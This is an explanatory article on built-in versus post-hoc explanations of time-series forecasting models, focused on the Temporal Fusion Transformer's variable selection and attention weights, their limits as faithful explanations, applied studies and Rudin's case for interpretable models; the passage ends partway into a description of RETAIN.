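# Built-in and post-hoc explanations of time-series forecasting models, and the problem of time order

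## Forecasting models and the two ways of explaining them

Time-series forecasting estimates a quantity's future values from its past values, usually along with other relevant data. Retailers forecast sales, power companies forecast demand and hospitals forecast admissions. The older statistical methods use formulas that an analyst can inspect, and *TsSHAP* (Raykar, Jati and colleagues, 2023) calls these methods inherently explainable. Deep neural networks often forecast better, but they have thousands to hundreds of millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from those why a particular forecast came out high. To explain these networks, some researchers design them with components that people can read as an explanation. Others leave the network unchanged and estimate from outside, after training, which inputs affected its output.

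### The shop's forecast

A shop might forecast the next 30 days of sales of each product from the last 90 days of history. Those 90 days are the look-back window, the stretch of past data that the model reads. The horizon is how many steps ahead a forecast reaches, so tomorrow's forecast has a horizon of 1 and the last one a horizon of 30. *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lim, Arık and colleagues, 2019) uses these settings on sales records from the grocery chain Favorita, which contain more than 130,000 series, one for each pairing of a product with a store.

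Past sales are only one of the inputs. Static inputs never change within a series: the product number, the store number, the city. They can still matter a good deal, since, as Arik and Pfister (2021), in *Interpretable Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, point out, a rural store may be busiest at weekends and a downtown one after working hours. Observed inputs are those that the shop can measure only up to today, such as the number of transactions at the tills. Known inputs are those that the shop has in advance, such as the day of the week, national holidays and its own planned promotions. A model can therefore use a promotion that lies twelve days ahead, but not the customer traffic of that day. Lim and colleagues put the whole arrangement into one line:

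$$\hat{y}(q, t, \tau) = f_q(\tau,\ y_{t-k:t},\ z_{t-k:t},\ x_{t-k:t+\tau},\ s)$$

Here *t* is today, *τ* is the horizon, and *k* is the length of the look-back window. Past sales are *y*, observed inputs are *z*, known inputs are *x*, and static inputs are *s*. Only *x* extends past today, up to the day the model is forecasting.

The *q* marks a quantile. For each future day, the model gives several values instead of a single best guess, typically the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of likely sales. If the 90th percentile for a Saturday is 160 units, the forecast implies a one-in-ten chance of selling more than that, and a shop that wants to avoid running out can use that figure to decide how much to stock.

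A model may forecast all 30 days at once, or it may forecast tomorrow, treat that forecast as an observed value, and use it to forecast the day after. *Time Series Forecasting With Deep Learning* (Lim and Zohren, 2020) describes two drawbacks of the step-by-step method. Small errors accumulate over the horizon, and the method needs future values of every other input, which do not exist for till transactions.

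### State and attention

Forecasting networks bring the past to bear on the future mainly by two mechanisms, and many use both.

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, processes the window one day at a time, in order, and updates a list of numbers called its state. By day 90 the state is a compressed record of the whole window. Each day, the network uses that day's inputs and the previous day's result to compute three sets of numbers between 0 and 1, called gates. The forget gate multiplies the old state, so a value near 0 erases an entry and a value near 1 keeps it. The input gate scales what the network adds to the state. The output gate controls how much of the state passes to the rest of the network. If a burst of sales enters the state on a Monday and the forget gate then stays at 0.5, half of the burst is left on Tuesday and an eighth on Thursday.

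The state depends on the order of the days, so processing the 90 days in reverse would produce a different one. Each entry combines sales, transactions and holidays from many days. This makes the state useful but also hard to interpret, because no entry shows how much the promotion on day 60 contributed.

Attention skips the chain and takes a weighted average over all the days together. The standard formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer network:

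$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Each day in the window has a key, a list of numbers that characterises the day, and a value, a list that holds the information to draw from it. *K* and *V* are the tables of all the keys and values. The position for which the network is computing a result, say next Saturday, has a query, and *Q* is the table of queries. The product *QK^T*, where *T* means that the rows of *K* are turned into columns, multiplies a query with each key entry by entry and adds up the results. This gives one score per day, which is high where query and key match. Longer queries and keys tend to produce larger scores, and very large scores make training stall, so the formula divides the scores by the square root of *d*, the length of a query or key. Softmax then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total of the results, which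 makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one.

With three days and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values were the units sold on those days (100, 50 and 40), the weighted average would be about 82.

The formula does not depend on the order of the days, so reordering them while keeping each day's key and value together leaves the average unchanged. Vaswani and colleagues therefore add to each input a pattern of numbers that marks its position in the sequence.

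Lim and Zohren present attention weights as an explanation, with a weight of 0.67 on last Saturday measuring how much that day mattered. One limit of this reading is that the weights in the formula apply to whole days, and each day's value usually already combines that day's variables. The shop therefore cannot use ordinary attention to find out whether last Saturday's sales or last Saturday's promotion mattered.

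### A score for every cell

The smallest unit that an explanation can credit is a cell, meaning one variable at one time step. An explanation that assigns a score to each input for one prediction goes by the name of attribution, and for a forecast it takes the form of a table. Suppose that today is a Saturday and the shop wants to know why the forecast for next Saturday is high. A few columns of the table might look like this, with invented scores in units sold, measured against the forecast that the model would give for typical inputs:

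| Variable | Two Saturdays ago | Last Saturday | Today | Next Saturday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold | +2 | +5 | +9 | not available |
| Till transactions | 0 | +1 | +2 | not available |
| Promotion | 0 | −3 | 0 | +14 |
| National holiday | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

The planned promotion adds 14 units to the forecast and the holiday subtracts 4. The −3 under last Saturday is there because a promotion inflated that day's sales, so the model discounts them a little. This score makes sense only when read with the +5 above it.

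Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik (2020), in *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, drew such a table as a heat map for the German drugstore chain Rossmann, with 10 variables down the side and 30 days along the bottom. Yellow cells marked values that raised the forecast and blue cells marked values that lowered it. The number of customers was the most important variable for the sample shown. The map covered one sample and one horizon, and every further horizon needs its own map. The Favorita data have 11 inputs for each past day, 8 known inputs for each coming day and 9 static inputs, which makes 1,239 possible scores for the thirtieth day and nearly 34,000 for the full month.

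A set of 34,000 scores is too large to read, so most methods condense it. Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, object to the most common way of doing this, which is to give one number per variable. That number hides when in the window a variable acted and how its influence changed across the horizon. In the table above, the promotion row would shrink to +11, hiding that one promotion pushed the forecast up while another pulled it down. Their own scores measure something slightly different, how much each cell reduced the forecast's error, so they can't be computed until the actual sales are known.

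Forecasting also differs from classification in that a forecasting model can predict many horizons, whereas a classification model gives one label to a whole series, such as "faulty" for a machine's sensor record. Kreuzer, Zdravkovic and Papapetrou (2025) stress in *PAX-TS* that a method designed to explain a single label does not automatically suit a model that outputs many values over time. Much of the research on explaining time-series models still concerns classification, according to *PatchDecomp* (2026), so good results there are weaker evidence that a method will work for forecasting.

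The shop may also want to know more than why the forecast for next Saturday is high. Raykar and colleagues distinguish a local explanation, which concerns the forecast for one point in time, from a global explanation, which concerns what the model relies on overall. They add a semi-local explanation for a future period, such as the next four weeks. Ozyegen and colleagues suggest building a global explanation by averaging local ones, but plain averaging lets positive and negative scores cancel, so Raykar and colleagues take absolute values first. With either method, the average can mislead about a single product. Promotions may be the most important input for the shop as a whole but have no effect on the forecast for salt.

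### Convincing and correct

A table of scores can look sensible and still be wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The paper is about language processing, but the distinction does not depend on language. Suppose the shop's promotions have always fallen at the end of the month, and the model has learned to raise its forecast based on the date, without using the promotion input. An explanation that assigns +14 to the promotion is plausible to a manager who has seen promotions increase sales for years, but it is not faithful. If the manager relies on it and plans a promotion for the middle of the month, the forecast will not change.

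Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that people's approval of an explanation is not a test of its faithfulness. Anyone able to judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because they could judge from the kind of highlight when to trust the output, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model worked.

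Researchers therefore have to measure faithfulness indirectly. A common test is to delete the highest-scored inputs and see how much the output changes. Such tests rest on assumptions, one being that each input contributes separately, which does not fit the discounted promotion in the table well. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because different tests can capture different aspects of it and the results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg would also ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which models and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful, because an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out.

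### Built-in and post-hoc explanations

A built-in explanation comes from the model's own components. The calculation that produces the forecast also produces the numbers that people read as its explanation. Some authors call such explanations "inherent", and *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment* (2026) uses "intrinsic" and "ante-hoc". Kreuzer and colleagues give the example of N-BEATS, a network that can output a trend and a seasonal curve which add up to the forecast. Lim and colleagues' Temporal Fusion Transformer supplies weights over variables and over days. Built-in explanations come with every forecast and need no extra computation, but developers have to design the model to produce them from the start.

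A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a model after training. Ozyegen and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which the method feeds altered inputs to the model, records how the predictions change, and uses those changes to score the inputs. For the shop, someone could replace last Saturday's sales with an average figure, run the model again and find that the forecast drops by 5 units. LIME and SHAP, the two best-known post-hoc methods, are elaborate versions of this procedure. Other methods use gradients, which measure how sharply the output or the error responds to a tiny change in each input.

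Explanation methods that only need to run the model work on almost any forecaster, which matters more as shops stop training their own models. Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026) presents pretrained models with 5 to 209 million parameters that forecast series absent from their training data, accept both observed and known inputs, and output quantiles. A shop that adopts such a model has to accept its architecture. *Chronos-2* (2026), which presents another pretrained forecaster, calls progress on interpretability essential but leaves it to future work.

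Much of the disagreement over the two approaches concerns time order. Lim and colleagues argue that conventional post-hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP ignore the order of the inputs and so explain forecasts poorly. In *NVExplain*, Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026) still criticize many existing methods on similar grounds. Other researchers have designed post-hoc methods for sequences. Built-in explanations are also disputed: Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must be verified by the same tests as any post-hoc method, and they cite work that casts doubt on attention weights in particular.

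## The Temporal Fusion Transformer

Bryan Lim, then an intern at Google Cloud, and three Google researchers made the fullest case for built-in explanations of forecasts with the Temporal Fusion Transformer, or TFT. They released the design in 2019 and published the final version in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2021. They wanted to go beyond ordinary attention, whose weights cover days but not variables. Some earlier networks did have built-in weights over variables, but they forecast only one step ahead, and their designers used the weights to explain single examples. The TFT produces weights over both variables and days for a forecast of many horizons, and a shop can pool them over thousands of forecasts to describe what the model relies on in general. Lim and colleagues also hold that such a model need not be less accurate than an opaque one, because a network that can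 reduce the influence of useless inputs should learn less noise, and the weights that reduce it are the same ones that people read as explanations.

The meaning of the weights depends on where the network uses them in its calculation. We can see this by following one forecast through the network, that of next Saturday's sales of one product in one Favorita store.

### A block that can switch itself off

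The network first turns every input into a list of numbers, always of the same length, which is 240 in the retail model. It learns one list for each category, such as each store number, and converts a quantity such as units sold by multiplying it by learned numbers.

Most later steps use the same building block, which Lim and colleagues call a gated residual network, or GRN. It takes a main input *a* and sometimes a second list *c*, the context:

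$$\eta_2 = \text{ELU}(W_2 a + W_3 c + b_2), \qquad \eta_1 = W_1 \eta_2 + b_1$$

$$\text{GRN}(a, c) = \text{LayerNorm}\big(a + \text{GLU}(\eta_1)\big)$$

$$\text{GLU}(\gamma) = \sigma(W_4 \gamma + b_4) \odot (W_5 \gamma + b_5)$$

Every *W* is a table of learned numbers and every *b* is a learned list. ELU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces a negative number *x* with *eˣ* − 1. This bend lets the block represent relationships that are not straight lines. In the third formula, the right-hand bracket is a proposed change to the input. The left-hand part is a gate, in which the function *σ* squeezes each entry to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. LayerNorm then rescales the result to keep its entries in a steady range.

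If one entry of *a* is 3 and the proposed change is 2, a gate of 0.9 makes the entry 4.8 before rescaling, and a gate of 0.05 makes it 3.1. If all the gates are close to 0, the block passes its input on almost unchanged. Lim and colleagues included the gates because nobody knows in advance how much processing a dataset needs, and a simpler model may do better on small or noisy data.

### Weights over variables

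For each day, the network joins the lists of all that day's variables into one long list, Ξ. A GRN turns this list into one score per variable, and softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$v_t = \text{softmax}\big(\text{GRN}(\Xi_t, c_s)\big)$$

The context *c<sub>s</sub>* carries information about the product and the store. Suppose last Saturday had only three variables: units sold with a score of 2, the promotion with 1 and till transactions with 0. Softmax, which also produces the attention weights over days, turns these scores into variable selection weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A score of −3 for till transactions would cut their weight to about 0.005, nearly removing them, although softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero.

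Meanwhile each variable's list passes through a GRN of its own, which is the same for every day. The network then adds up the processed lists, each multiplied by its weight:

$$\tilde{\xi}_t = \sum_{j} v_t^{(j)}\, \tilde{\xi}_t^{(j)}$$

If the first entries of the three processed lists are 1.0, 0.5 and −2.0, the first entry of the sum is 0.67 + 0.12 − 0.18, or 0.61. Till transactions have the smallest weight, but they moved this entry more than the promotion did because −2.0 is larger in size than 0.5. A selection weight is therefore a share in a mixture, with no plus or minus sign and no units, so it cannot replace the +14 that the attribution table gave to next Saturday's promotion.

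Static inputs, past inputs and known future inputs each have a separate selection network, and the weights sum to one within each group. A weight of 0.3 among eleven past inputs therefore does not indicate the same importance as a weight of 0.3 among eight future inputs. An input that is alone in its group always gets a weight of 1, however useful it is. In the electricity data, the customer's identifier is the only static input, so its weight is 1.000.

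### Static inputs and the order of days

The model processes the static inputs first. Their selection network runs without any context, and four further GRNs turn its result into four context vectors. The vector *c<sub>s</sub>* influences the choice of variables on every day, *c<sub>c</sub>* and *c<sub>h</sub>* set the LSTM's starting state and starting result, and *c<sub>e</sub>* is used after the LSTM. A rural store and a downtown store can thus have different variable weights and different starting values in the LSTM, even if their sales histories are identical.

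The LSTM stage has an encoder, which runs through the past days with all their inputs, and a decoder, which then runs through the 30 coming days with only the known inputs. The LSTM's output for each day depends on the days before it, so the network needs no positional pattern like the one Vaswani and colleagues added to the Transformer. Lim and colleagues also used the LSTM because a single day's figure often means little without its neighbours. A figure of 90 units, for example, may be a peak or part of a steady climb.

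A gated skip connection then adds each day's own variable mixture to the LSTM's output for that day, *φ*, and a GRN brings in the static context:

$$\tilde{\phi}(t,n) = \text{LayerNorm}\big(\tilde{\xi}_{t+n} + \text{GLU}(\phi(t,n))\big), \qquad \theta(t,n) = \text{GRN}\big(\tilde{\phi}(t,n),\, c_e\big)$$

Here *n* counts days from today, so if today is a Saturday, last Saturday is −7 and next Saturday is 7. By this point the list for last Saturday also contains some information from the Fridays and Thursdays before it, and any attention weight on last Saturday applies to this mixture.

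### One attention pattern from several heads

The attention stage identifies distant days that are relevant to next Saturday. The network masks later positions by setting their weights to zero, so Saturday's result can draw only on the past days and the coming days up to and including Saturday.

Transformers usually run several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, so that one can pick up a weekly pattern while another follows recent days. In the ordinary design, each head has its own query, key and value tables, and one more learned table mixes the heads' combined results. This makes the attention weights hard to interpret. For example, head A might give last Saturday, yesterday and today weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while head B gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The average weights are 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35, but these may not reflect how much each day affects the output, because the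 heads apply their weights to different values and the final table can scale each head's result differently.

But each head averages different values. If head A's values for the three days are 100, 50 and 40, its result is 84. If head B's values are 20, 60 and 10, its result is 26. The mean of the two results is 55. The averaged weights give 66.5 with head A's values and 26.5 with head B's, a mean of 46.5, so they do not reproduce what the network computed. The mixing table may then count one head's result ten times as heavily as the other's, or subtract it.

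Lim and colleagues changed the design so that all heads share one value table:

$$\tilde{H} = \left\{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{h=1}^{m} A\big(QW_Q^{(h)},\, KW_K^{(h)}\big)\right\} V W_V$$

Here *m* is the number of heads, *A* is the softmax step that produces the weights, and *W<sub>V</sub>* no longer has a head number. If both heads in the example use the values 100, 50 and 40, head A's result is still 84, head B's is 49, and their mean is 66.5. Applying the averaged weights 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35 to the same values also gives 66.5. The network now uses exactly the averaged pattern at this stage, so a single table of weights describes all the heads.

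The drawback is that head B loses its private values. The shared design is still more flexible than a single head, because each head can learn its own pattern over time. Lim and colleagues also use only one attention layer to keep the weights readable, because a second layer would average lists in which the first had already mixed all the days.

### From attention to quantiles

The result of attention for next Saturday, *β*, passes through one more gated skip connection and one more GRN. A last skip connection then runs around the whole attention stage:

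$$\delta = \text{LayerNorm}\big(\theta + \text{GLU}(\beta)\big), \qquad \psi = \text{GRN}(\delta), \qquad \tilde{\psi} = \text{LayerNorm}\big(\tilde{\phi} + \text{GLU}(\psi)\big)$$

If the final gate is nearly shut, the forecast comes almost entirely from the LSTM stage. The network still outputs a full set of attention weights, and the weights alone don't show that the gate is nearly shut.

Each quantile *q* then has its own small linear formula:

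$$\hat{y}(q,t,\tau) = W_q\, \tilde{\psi}(t,\tau) + b_q$$

The quantiles differ only in this last line, so the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles share one set of variable weights and one set of attention weights. A shop therefore cannot use these weights to find out why its forecast range for Saturday is so wide.

Training uses a loss that penalises the two directions of error differently. The subscript + means that a negative difference counts as zero:

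$$\text{QL}(y,\hat{y},q) = q\,(y-\hat{y})_+ + (1-q)\,(\hat{y}-y)_+$$

If the network forecasts a 90th percentile of 160 units, actual sales of 170 give a loss of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and sales of 150 give a loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1. To keep this loss low, the network must forecast a value that sales rarely exceed.

### Accuracy, and which parts earn their place

Lim and colleagues tested the TFT on four datasets. The hourly electricity use of 370 customers and the hourly occupancy of 440 freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area are simple datasets, with no observed inputs beyond the past values of the series itself. The Favorita sales dataset has every kind of input. The fourth dataset, the daily volatility of 31 stock indices, tests whether a network this large overfits, because it is noisy and has only about 100,000 samples, compared with half a million for each of the others.

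The models compared with the Temporal Fusion Transformer included several neural networks and, on the two simple datasets, the classical methods ARIMA and ETS. Three of the networks came second in at least one comparison. ConvTrans is a Transformer that forecasts step by step, Seq2Seq is an LSTM encoder and decoder, and MQRNN is a recurrent network that outputs quantiles for all horizons together. The scores in the table are quantile losses, doubled and divided by the sum of the absolute actual values. For the median forecast, P50, this equals the total absolute error divided by that sum, so 0.055 means the errors add up to 5.5% of the electricity used.

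| Data | Look-back window → horizons | TFT, P50 | Next best, P50 | TFT, P90 | Next best, P90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 168 hours → 24 hours | 0.055 | 0.059 (ConvTrans) | 0.027 | 0.034 (ConvTrans) |
| Traffic | 168 hours → 24 hours | 0.095 | 0.105 (Seq2Seq) | 0.070 | 0.075 (Seq2Seq) |
| Retail (log sales) | 90 days → 30 days | 0.354 | 0.379 (MQRNN) | 0.147 | 0.152 (MQRNN) |
| Volatility | 252 trading days → 5 days | 0.039 | 0.042 (Seq2Seq, MQRNN) | 0.020 | 0.021 (Seq2Seq) |

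On average, the TFT's losses were 7% below the next best model's at P50 and 9% below at P90. Some of the larger gaps further down the rankings are partly due to the set-up, because Lim and colleagues had to fill in the unknown future inputs of the retail and volatility data with the last available value for the step-by-step models. MQRNN and Seq2Seq did not need this, so the narrower margins over them are the better measure. The comparison uses models from 2019, and newer forecasters have since changed the ranking. The results still support the modest claim that a network could have readable parts and match or beat the opaque networks of its day. Training the electricity model took just over six hours on one graphics processor.

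To find out which parts were responsible, Lim and colleagues removed them one at a time and retrained the network. The removals most relevant to explanation are those that freeze the weights. Replacing the variable selection weights with learned coefficients that stay the same for every product and every day raised the P90 loss by about 4.1% on average. Lim and colleagues also replaced the attention weights with a fixed learned table, so that the network could no longer weight days differently in different situations, and, in a separate test, replaced the LSTM stage with ordinary positional patterns. These last two changes raised the P90 loss by more than 6% on average, and by more than 20% on some datasets. Setting the static context vectors to zero and attaching the static inputs to every day instead raised it by about 2.6%. Removing the gates raised it by 1.9%, with the largest increase,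 4.1%, on the small volatility dataset.

On the electricity data, the network had a lower P50 loss without its LSTM stage, perhaps because usage there depends so strongly on the time of day that the same hour on earlier days is a better predictor than the previous hour. The comparison slightly favours the full model, because the reduced versions ran with settings that Lim and colleagues had tuned for it.

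The frozen-weight results are the original paper's best evidence that the weights contribute to forecast accuracy. If weights that vary from case to case improve the forecast, they respond to something in the inputs that is relevant to it. But the variable with the largest weight is not necessarily the one that matters most, as the arithmetic with till transactions showed.

### Reading the variable weights

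Lim and colleagues propose three uses for the weights, one of which is to rank the variables. They collected the selection weights over the whole retail test set and recorded each variable's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The medians were as follows.

| Variable | Among past inputs | Among future inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Log sales | 0.324 | not available |
| National holiday | 0.138 | 0.220 |
| Month | 0.122 | 0.155 |
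| Day of month | 0.089 | 0.116 |
| Oil price | 0.081 | not available |
| Promotion | 0.075 | 0.170 |
| Local holiday | 0.068 | 0.151 |
| Store open | 0.044 | 0.095 |
| Till transactions | 0.033 | not available |
| Regional holiday | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Day of week | 0.007 | 0.065 |

Among the static inputs, the product number ranked first at 0.230 and the store number second at 0.161. Lim and colleagues find the rankings reassuring. Past sales should rank first because forecasts extrapolate from them, and people spend more during promotions and holidays.

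This checks only plausibility, and a retailer might question parts of the table. The day of the week has a weight close to zero, although grocery sales follow a weekly pattern and so do the same model's attention weights. The network may have got the pattern from the sales of earlier weeks and made little use of the day label. If so, a reader who took the table as a list of what drives sales would wrongly conclude that the day of the week hardly matters.

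The holiday weight is odd in a different way. Its 10th percentile among future inputs is 0.145, so nine in ten of the weights were higher, yet most days in any month are not national holidays. The variable evidently gets a large weight on ordinary days too, when its value is "no holiday". The figure of 0.220 therefore can't mean that holidays account for a fifth of sales, or even that a holiday affected a typical forecast. The test set is also narrow, covering every series but only one 30-day period, roughly January 2016, and the training data stop at the start of December 2015.

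The other datasets give similar rankings. For electricity, the hour of the day has the largest median weight among past inputs, 0.462 against 0.359 for past usage, which fits the finding that the network for this dataset did better without its LSTM. For volatility, the day of the month has a median weight of 0.635 among future inputs, but the 10th percentile is 0.069 and the 90th is 0.913. Lim and colleagues suggest that this reflects a known turn-of-the-month effect in stock markets. Because the weight varies so much, the median is a poor guide to any single forecast.

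Applied researchers have continued to interpret the weights in the same way. In *Efficacy of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Runoff Simulation*, Rasiya Koya and Roy (2025) trained the model to estimate daily river flow from the weather in 531 river basins in the United States. They call this simulation because the aim is to reproduce how rain becomes river flow, not to forecast future days. Rain and snowfall had the largest weights, followed by solar radiation, which they connect with melting snow. Among the static inputs, the soil's capacity to hold water had the largest weight. These rankings agree with hydrology, and they treat the agreement as validation.

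The data contain three versions of each weather variable, each from a different source. The network put more weight on rainfall from Daymet than on rainfall from the other two sources, and Rasiya Koya and Roy take this as a sign that Daymet's rainfall data are better. The weights are weak evidence for that, because three measurements of the same rain are nearly interchangeable. A network could divide the weight among them in many ways and forecast about equally well, and a second network with a different random start might put the most weight on another source. Training on each source alone and comparing the errors would give better evidence.

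*Interpretable Short-Term Electric Load Forecasting* (Nicola, Ghione and colleagues, 2026) compares a TFT with an LSTM at forecasting the next 24 hours of electricity use in a university building in Palermo from the previous week's data. The TFT's average error was 7.40%, against 9.87% for the LSTM, which had about an eighth as many parameters. In the TFT, past electricity use had the largest weight, solar radiation stood out among the weather variables, and the day of the week had more weight than the month.

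To check this ranking, Nicola and colleagues removed the inputs one at a time, starting with the lowest-weighted, and trained a new model after each removal. They kept the calendar inputs throughout because these cost nothing to obtain. The error jumped only when they removed past electricity use. If the weights measured how much each input contributes to accuracy, the error should have risen in step with the weight removed. They conclude that a model with only past electricity use and the calendar inputs might do about as well as the full one.

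The weights identified the top variable correctly, but the weather variables received more weight than their value justified. The test is limited because each retrained model is a new model. The original may have used solar radiation while its replacement got the same information from the load curve. The experiment shows which inputs a forecaster needs, which can differ from the inputs a particular forecaster used.

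### Reading the attention weights

The second use is to find recurring patterns in time. Since there is a single averaged pattern, the attention result for horizon *τ* is one weighted sum,

$$\beta(t,\tau) = \sum_{n} \alpha(t,n,\tau)\, \tilde{\theta}(t,n)$$

in which *α(t, n, τ)* is the weight on position *n*, and *θ̃* is the list for that position after multiplication by the shared value table. Lim and colleagues collected these weights over the whole test set. For electricity and traffic, they spike at daily intervals. For retail there is a weaker weekly pattern, and the last few days before the forecast dominate. For volatility the weights are spread evenly over the year on average, and the attention stage then works like a moving average that smooths out noise.

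The network learned without a fixed seasonal rule for days or weeks, which an analyst must specify in many classical methods. Lim and colleagues see practical value in this. If the weights peak at the very start of the look-back window, for instance, a developer could try a longer window. In the traffic data, Arik and Pfister describe peaks about 24 hours apart, at the same time of day as the hour being forecast, and they argue that confirming known patterns in this way helps to build trust. The pattern is believable because people already knew about rush hour, but that is knowledge about traffic rather than about the network.

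The river study offers firmer evidence. Its attention weights repeat by season, with wider spreads in the same months of earlier years. If the network benefits from those distant months, a longer window should improve its accuracy, and Rasiya Koya and Roy tried windows from one to five years. With a one-year window, the two models were almost level, with median scores of 0.821 and 0.820 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The LSTM's accuracy barely changed with longer windows. The TFT's improved, then fell at five years, which they attribute to losing nearly half the training sequences. This supports the reading that the attention stage draws on earlier years, although it does not confirm any particular peak.

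For the Palermo building, Nicola and colleagues compared the attention weights for forecasts 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours ahead, all starting from midnight. At every horizon, the weights peaked around 11:00 to 12:00 on each past day. The peaks did not shift with the hour being forecast, so they mean something different from what the traffic peaks seem to mean. Even forecasts for a Sunday put their weight on working days. The building uses most power around noon, when the sun is also strongest, so Nicola and colleagues suggest that the attention stage estimates how high the daily peak will be, and that later layers adjust the forecast to the hour and the type of day.

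If they are right, a facilities manager who read the chart as "the forecast for 6 a.m. depends on what happened at noon" would be right about the attention stage but would describe the forecast poorly, because it may depend far more on the layers after attention, which have no published weights. Nicola and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and did not test it by altering the noon hours and checking how the forecast changed.

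### Detecting unusual periods

The third use turns the attention weights into an alarm. If a network normally spreads its weights in a certain way and one day spreads them very differently, something may have changed in the series. Lim and colleagues compute the average pattern for each horizon, written *ᾱ(τ)*, and then measure how far the pattern at time *t* departs from it:

$$\kappa(p,q) = \sqrt{1 - \sum_j \sqrt{p_j q_j}}, \qquad \text{dist}(t) = \frac{1}{\tau_{max}} \sum_{\tau=1}^{\tau_{max}} \kappa\big(\bar{\alpha}(\tau),\, \alpha(t,\tau)\big)$$

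The distance *κ* between two sets of weights is 0 if they are identical and 1 if no position has weight in both. For example, suppose the average pattern puts 0.25 on each of four past days, and today's weights are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The square roots of the products of matching weights then sum to about 0.89, and the distance is about 0.33. The function dist(*t*) averages this distance over all horizons.

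Lim and colleagues applied this distance measure to the volatility of the S&P 500 from 2001 to 2015 and counted periods with a distance above 0.3 as significant. The distance peaked when volatility was high, including during the 2008 financial crisis. The network spread its weights evenly over the past year in calm periods but concentrated them on sharp changes of trend in turbulent ones.

Crises are publicly recorded, so this use comes closer to an outside check than the variable table does, but it is still a weak one. The network forecasts volatility and also gives past volatility the most weight among its past inputs, so the alarm partly restates the input. Lim and colleagues also check the alarm on the years they used to train the network, 2001 to 2015. They give no derivation for the threshold of 0.3, and they compare the peaks with the volatility curve by eye. The exercise was not designed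 to show whether the alarm sounds before or after volatility rises, which an investor would want to know.

The Palermo study is a fairer test, because Nicola and colleagues gave their model no information about holidays or the academic calendar. They set the threshold at 0.51, the 85th percentile of the distances in their test year. The days above it largely overlapped with the summer and winter breaks, two midterm exam periods and national holidays. The distance was largest in Christmas week, when almost all the attention weight fell on the working hours of 22, 23 and 28 December, the few days when the building was not idling.

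This comparison was also visual, and a rough count weakens it. A threshold at the 85th percentile always flags about 54 of the 358 test days. The two breaks and two exam periods total 75 days, so at least 21 of those days were not flagged. Still, the flagged days mostly fell within such periods, which suggests that the distance responds to real changes in how people used the building.

The attention pattern signaled that the week was unusual, but it did not make the forecasts good on the holidays. In every year, the model did worse than its yearly average on Epiphany, Easter Monday and Palermo's feast of Saint Rosalia. When Nicola and colleagues added a yes-or-no input for holidays, the number of holidays with below-average accuracy fell from 32 to 15 out of 52.

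## Other forecasters that explain themselves

Nobody can calculate a forecast from the Temporal Fusion Transformer's published weights. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known argument for demanding more than such weights in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2019.

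Rudin writes mainly about courts and hospitals, where a wrong prediction can deprive people of their freedom or harm their health. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if a company keeps it secret. The usual way to explain such a model is to fit a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin objects that if the imitation matched the original everywhere, it could replace it, so any simpler imitation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, its explanations are wrong in the other 10%, and users cannot tell which cases those are.

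An imitation can match a model's output perfectly and still explain it wrongly, because the imitation might use different inputs. Rudin gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data, so an imitation could reproduce many of the predictions from race. It would then wrongly attribute a predicted arrest to the person being black, although the model never used race.

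Rudin recommends models that are "constrained in model form", so that they are useful to someone or respect what experts know about the subject. For example, a model's output might always rise when a certain input rises, or might be the sum of a separate effect for each input. The calculation itself is then the explanation. She gives no single definition and describes a range from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones.

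Rudin's argument works best against imitations of a model that are meant to cover every case. It applies less well to a table of scores that is meant to explain only one forecast. For any forecaster with a built-in explanation, her standard still suggests checking whether a reader could work out the forecast from the explanation alone.

### Weights that a reader can multiply out

*RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) predicts from a patient's past medical visits whether a doctor will diagnose heart failure. This is classification, but the design has influenced forecasting too. An ordinary recurrent network mixes all the visits in its state, while RETAIN keeps them separate and uses recurrent networks only to produce weights.

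For each visit *j*, the model multiplies the recorded diagnoses, medicines and procedures by a learned table, *W<sub>emb</sub>*, to get a list of numbers *v<sub>j</sub>*. Two recurrent networks then run through the visits from latest to earliest. One produces a single weight *α<sub>j</sub>* for each visit, and these weights sum to one. The other produces a list *β<sub>j</sub>* of numbers between −1 and 1, one for each entry of *v<sub>j</sub>*. The model adds up the weighted visits, and a last table *W* and a constant turn the total into a score, which the model converts into a probability:

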